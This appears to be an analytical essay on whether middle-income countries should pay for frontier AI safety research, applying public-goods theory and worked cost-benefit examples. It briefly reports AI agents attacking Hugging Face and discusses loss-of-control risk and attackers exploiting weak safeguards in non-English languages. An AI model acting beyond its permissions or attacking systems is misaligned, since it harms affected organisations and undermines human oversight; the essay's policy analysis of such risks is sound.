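1. Risks from frontier models reach middle-income countries.
2. Researchers there can add something that would otherwise be missing.
3. Developers or governments will act on what the researchers find.
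4. The benefit is greater than the same money would bring elsewhere.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If a project has a 50% chance of adding something new, and developers have a 40% chance of acting on that contribution, the project has only a 20% chance of doing any good.

### Exposure to frontier risks

The first premise is easiest to support for cyberattacks. A hacker can attack a hospital in Nairobi from anywhere, and the hospital probably runs much of the same software as one in London. The first users of Claude Mythos Preview searched software for flaws to repair, and an attacker with a model like it could search the hospital's software in the same way.

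The harm AI has already done in these countries is weaker evidence for funding frontier safety research than it seems. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes altered audio clips and automated accounts that spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's elections. It also reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. But Kenya voted in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A sceptic can say that such harms come from cheap tools and that studying the strongest models would not have prevented them.

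Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, separate "proximate" risks of this kind from "structural" ones, such as advanced systems that pursue harmful goals and the concentration of power in a few companies or states. They point out that proximate risks can lead to structural ones, since disinformation weakens the institutions meant to oversee AI. That is a fair reply, but it supports work on elections and the media at least as much as research on frontier models.

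There is less evidence for the risk of losing control of AI than for the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the risk is no longer purely theoretical, but a disaster on a national scale is still only a forecast. If one happened, having no AI developers of its own would not protect a country.

Exposure to a danger does not determine who should pay to reduce it. Every country is exposed to asteroids, but only one needs to build a system that can deflect them. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) takes this example from a book by Scott Barrett, an economist who studies why countries pay for such projects or leave them to others.

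### Three kinds of public good

A published method for aligning AI systems would be a public good, because one country's use of it would leave just as much for everyone else, and nobody could exclude a country that hadn't paid. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting others pay. Governments overcome this problem at home by collecting taxes, but there is no world government to do the same, as Barrett explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

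How serious the problem is depends on how individual efforts combine.

| Kind of good | What sets the amount everyone receives | Example from outside AI | Safety work that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summation | The total of all contributions | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Collecting reports of AI incidents |
| Best-shot | The single best effort | Developing a polio vaccine | Finding a general alignment method |
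| Weakest-link | The worst effort | Eradicating smallpox | Preventing theft of a dangerous model wherever a copy exists |

Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave with each type of good. Jack Hirshleifer had introduced both rules into the theory, which predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and the experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who neglects a weakest-link good lowers their own protection too, whereas with a best-shot good each person can hope that somebody else will make the effort.

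One country may still fund a best-shot good alone if it gains enough from it. An American charity funded the research on both main polio vaccines, and the whole world used the results. The chance to benefit from research that others fund gives a middle-income country a reason to wait for them to pay.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three kinds of public good to AI. It treats common safety standards as a summation good, because developers could move to places with lax rules if only some countries took part. It treats basic monitoring as a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone. Its examples of best-shot goods are technical breakthroughs, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended.

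Safeguards in a national language are largely a local good, because most of the people they protect speak that language. They are also partly a weakest-link good, because attackers anywhere can use the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest. Fixing this weakness does not require every government to act, as eradicating smallpox did, because the developer can repair the model for all its users once somebody has found the fault.

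### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a research project costs $2 million, about what India allocated to its whole safety programme over five years, and yields benefits worth $100 million worldwide. A middle-income country receives 1% of the benefit, or $1 million. A second project, which tests safeguards in the country's own language, also costs $2 million and yields benefits worth $3 million at home.

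| Project | Country's cost | Country's benefit | Net result | Return per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global project, paid for alone | $2 million | $1 million | −$1 million | $0.50 |
| Global project, shared by ten such countries | $200,000 | $1 million | +$800,000 | $5.00 |
| Local-language test, paid for alone | $2 million | $3 million | +$1 million | $1.50 |

The country loses by paying for the global project alone, even though the world would gain 50 times the cost. Ten such countries gain a combined $8 million if they fund it together. The local test is worth funding without partners, but it returns less per dollar than the shared project.

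Barrett states the general condition. Let C be the cost, B₁ the benefit to the country that gains most, and B₂ to B_N the benefits to the others. One country has a reason to pay alone if B₁ is greater than C. The difficult case is

B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N > C > B₁

in which all the countries would be better off sharing the cost but none would pay it alone. If some large country received 20% of the benefit in the example, it would gain $20 million and could sensibly pay the whole $2 million. The ten smaller countries would then do best to let it.

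If no such country exists, the ten still have to deal with free-riding among themselves. If one refuses to pay, the other nine pay about $222,000 each and still net about $778,000 each, while the tenth receives its $1 million without paying. Any three of the countries would still come out ahead if they covered the whole cost themselves, so each country can hope to be one of the seven that don't pay.

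The ten countries could agree to start only if all of them sign, so that a country that stayed out would get nothing. But the threat is hard to believe, because once nine have signed, they would lose $7 million in gains by cancelling the project. According to Barrett, such threats become less credible as the number of countries grows. A better solution is to add something that only members receive, such as early access to the results, jobs for their researchers or a vote on the next project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals for joint laboratories that would pool money and talent in roughly this way, including a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory". It also suggests that a share of AI resources could attract countries far from the frontier.

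The example so far has assumed success. The shared project breaks even for its members if it has a 20% chance of success, whereas the local test needs a 67% chance. The local test is therefore worth paying for only if the government is fairly sure that somebody will use the result.

### What would otherwise be missing

The best-shot model, in which only the best alignment method counts, is discouraging for small teams. Under this model, a laboratory in Nairobi with eight GPUs seems to have nothing to add to the work of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

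That conclusion would follow if everyone knew in advance whose attempt would be best. Suppose instead that the large laboratories have a 50% chance of finding a method worth $10 billion, and that the Nairobi team, working independently on a different idea, has a 2% chance. The team makes a difference only if the large laboratories fail, so it raises the world's chance of success by half of 2%, or one percentage point. That is worth $100 million, the same as the global project in the example. If the team tries the large laboratories' idea with fewer GPUs, it will probably succeed only where they do and so add almost nothing.

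The 2% is the doubtful number, because nobody knows how to estimate it for a particular team. Governments have more evidence that local researchers can contribute to language testing, where these countries may have a comparative advantage. Medical research shows why others may not do this work first. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affected the world's poorest people. American researchers had a strong reason to develop a polio vaccine because polio also affected Americans, but they had much less reason to work on diseases found only in the tropics. Weak safeguards in Chichewa are more like those tropical diseases than like polio.

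Companies may also spend too little on general safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research requires money up front and produces knowledge that competitors can use, so a company gets back only part of what its work is worth. It concludes that public grants remain essential. This is a good reason for some government to pay, but the worked example suggests that large, rich countries should pay first.

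### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The third of the four premises has the weakest evidence. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a frontier developer changed a model because of a safety test from a middle-income country. The International Network's anonymous tests can't provide one because outsiders don't know which models to recheck.

Some influence may have gone unrecorded, because developers rarely explain why they changed a model. For example, published tests may have helped narrow the gap in refusal rates between English and African languages. But developers also had commercial reasons to improve their models' performance in African languages, and better general training could have narrowed the gap even if no one was trying to.

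*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances offer little competitive edge, so rival companies and countries can cooperate by sharing them, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. But this argument is only about incentives, and acting on a finding costs more than sharing it. Blomquist and colleagues describe the opposite incentive: a company pays the full cost of a safety measure, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

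Blomquist and colleagues distinguish research that is separate from making models more capable, such as testing methods and incident response plans, from research that is hard to separate from it, such as technical alignment. Governments and companies will probably share the first kind more readily. Most of what a small institute can do is of that kind, which improves its chances of joining a common project, though developers would still be free to ignore its work.

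A government can avoid the problem by acting on the findings itself. An education ministry choosing a chatbot for schools can reject one that gives dangerous answers in Marathi, whatever the developer thinks of the test. A regulator can go further if the law allows it, as Brazil's data protection authority did with Meta. The premise is therefore much more likely to hold for a local test that a public buyer or regulator is waiting for than for a general finding that only a developer in California can use.

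Better evidence would not cost much to collect. An institute that found 200 failures in a model could report a random half of them to the developer and retest all 200 on the next version. If the new version improved more on the reported failures than on the others, the reporting probably made the difference. The institute should leave the most dangerous failures out of the experiment and report them immediately.

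### Competing uses of the money

The fourth premise faces the most familiar objection, that poor people have more urgent needs. According to Dennis and colleagues, nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track for 2030. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks access to electricity. On this view, AI safety is a luxury that countries buy after meeting their basic needs.

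African governments mostly seem to put development first. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and public statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14 strategies and the emphasis on safety as low in six. These ratings are their own judgments, and public documents show how a government talks about AI more reliably than how it spends money. A different measure from Segun and colleagues also suggests that safety is a lower priority, since only 26.8% of the African states covered showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

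Iluobe and Selvan offer two replies to the luxury argument. They argue that the most important risks for Africa, such as disinformation and surveillance, are already present. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly political, because large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. Neither reply shows that money does more good when spent on frontier research than on vaccines.

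Vaccines are a demanding comparison. By Barrett's account, eradicating smallpox cost about $98 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a return of $459 for each dollar at a 3% discount rate. India alone gained $722 million a year. Barrett considers eradication perhaps the best investment in any global good, and few health programmes return nearly as much. But a programme that returned only six dollars per dollar would still beat both of the worthwhile projects in the worked example.

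Much of the money for safety research would come from other AI spending, which is already heavy, rather than from clinics. In their 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on the benefits of investing in AI-specific infrastructure, partly because many poorer countries lack the specialists to use it. Moving one per cent of India's compute allocation to safety would more than triple the country's safety budget. A finance minister could still argue that the whole AI budget should go to health, but a government that has already decided to buy GPUs cannot easily claim that the country is too poor to test the systems it runs on them.

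Drawing skilled people away from other work may matter more than the money spent. A Kenyan who can design a good evaluation could also build a tool that helps nurses recognise sepsis. The conflict is smaller when the same tests serve both safety research and local needs such as health care.

Foreign aid would not remove the trade-off. If a donor paid for an AI institute by cutting a school programme, the country would lose the programme even though its own budget didn't change. Anand (2002), in *Financing the Provision of Global Public Goods*, argues that governments should finance global public goods from sources other than development aid, and examines whether spending on them crowds out ordinary development projects. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers a better model. From 1990 it compensated developing countries for the agreed extra costs of complying. Rich countries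 could similarly pay for the part of a middle-income country's research that mainly benefits others, with money on top of existing aid.

### Rules that protect incumbents

If a country pays for safety research, large companies may use the results to justify rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) warned that licensing requirements for AI models would favour the big developers and make it harder for start-ups to enter the market. A start-up in São Paulo that had to commission the same tests as Google would spend a much larger share of its income on them.

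Developing countries raised a similar concern in climate negotiations, fearing that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation. Negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but have different duties. AI rules can also set different duties for different parties. South Korea's compute threshold, though flawed, exempts small developers from the duties meant for frontier models.

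The objection applies more to badly designed rules than to research. Independent evaluators could help a local company by showing that its small model poses little danger and does not need an expensive licence. Without such evaluators, a government that wants to exempt its own start-ups has to rely on evidence from the start-ups' competitors. Still, research does not guarantee good rules. Large developers can cite security to restrict access, sometimes with good reason, and a local institute's warnings about misuse could strengthen their case.

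### Lending legitimacy to decisions made elsewhere

An organisation that includes Kenya can call its rules international even if the United States and Britain wrote them. Kenya's membership therefore benefits the other members, but it may put Kenya at a disadvantage by making it harder to object later. *Cross-Cutting Issues* concludes that developing countries are "more takers than makers of the global agenda", because most lack the capacity to negotiate over global public goods or to carry out what others agree.

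The phrase "global public good" can hide a disagreement. Anomaly argues that economists should distinguish outcomes people want from those they ought to want according to some moral theory. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but governments disagree about how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in the risk. A strict testing rule could be a public good for one country and a burden for another. Blomquist and colleagues add a criticism from postcolonial writers on climate policy, who argue that seemingly neutral international rules can be used for economic control.

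Calling AI safety everyone's responsibility may weaken the responsibility of the developers and leading states that create most of the danger. One could argue that the developers should pay for the research, and compulsory insurance is one way to make them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI companies to join a mutual insurer, which they would own together, would in effect make them fund safety research jointly. But insurers would have little reason to fund speculative methods that have no bearing on existing products, and evaluators who depend on developers' money may be reluctant to publish damaging results.

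Refusing to take part protects a country's reputation but gives it no more control. India, for example, had no say in the International Network's Hindi and Telugu tests. A country that brings its own results is harder to include only for show. Segun and colleagues want African countries to join the debate from a stronger position, and they propose an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual safety forum under the African Union.

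Peacekeeping shows how paying for a project could give countries bargaining power. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have the most say over which missions go ahead, and they pay most of the cost. Barrett observes that the more widely countries share the cost, the greater the pressure to change the council's voting rules or membership. By the same logic, ten middle-income countries that paid for a joint test could reasonably demand to choose its questions and to publish a dissent. If the other partners refused, the ten could spend the money on local tests instead.

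### What a country gains from its own evaluators

The worked example includes only the value of research findings, but a country that pays for research also gets people who know how to do it. Much of the benefit of their expertise stays in the country, so free-riding is less of a problem. A foreign institute may publish a good report on a model, but it won't send staff to explain to Brazil's regulator which parts apply to Brazilian hospitals.

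Governments would most often need such people to help them regulate AI. When a developer tells a ministry that its model is safe in Portuguese, the ministry needs someone who knows which languages the developer tested, who graded the answers and how many failures the grader probably missed. Without that knowledge, the ministry can accept the claim or ban the product, and either could be a serious mistake. This benefit doesn't depend on the weakest premise, that developers will act on the evaluators' research.

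Independence has some value of its own. Government-employed evaluators can disagree with a developer without losing a client, though they may hesitate to embarrass their own government. They can also check the claims of foreign governments, which have their own reasons to exaggerate or play down a danger.

Expertise in a crisis is harder to value because nobody knows how often crises will happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team costs $1 million a year and could prevent $50 million of damage in a serious AI-assisted attack. The team would break even if such an attack happened once every 50 years. It has to exist before the attack, because a government can't train evaluators in a week and foreign experts will be busy at home.

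Such a team would have helped Kenya when Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, even if it didn't know which algorithms were weak. It could have kept a list of the encryption that Kenya's banks, hospitals and ministries use, and told the finance ministry which systems to move to the post-quantum standards first.
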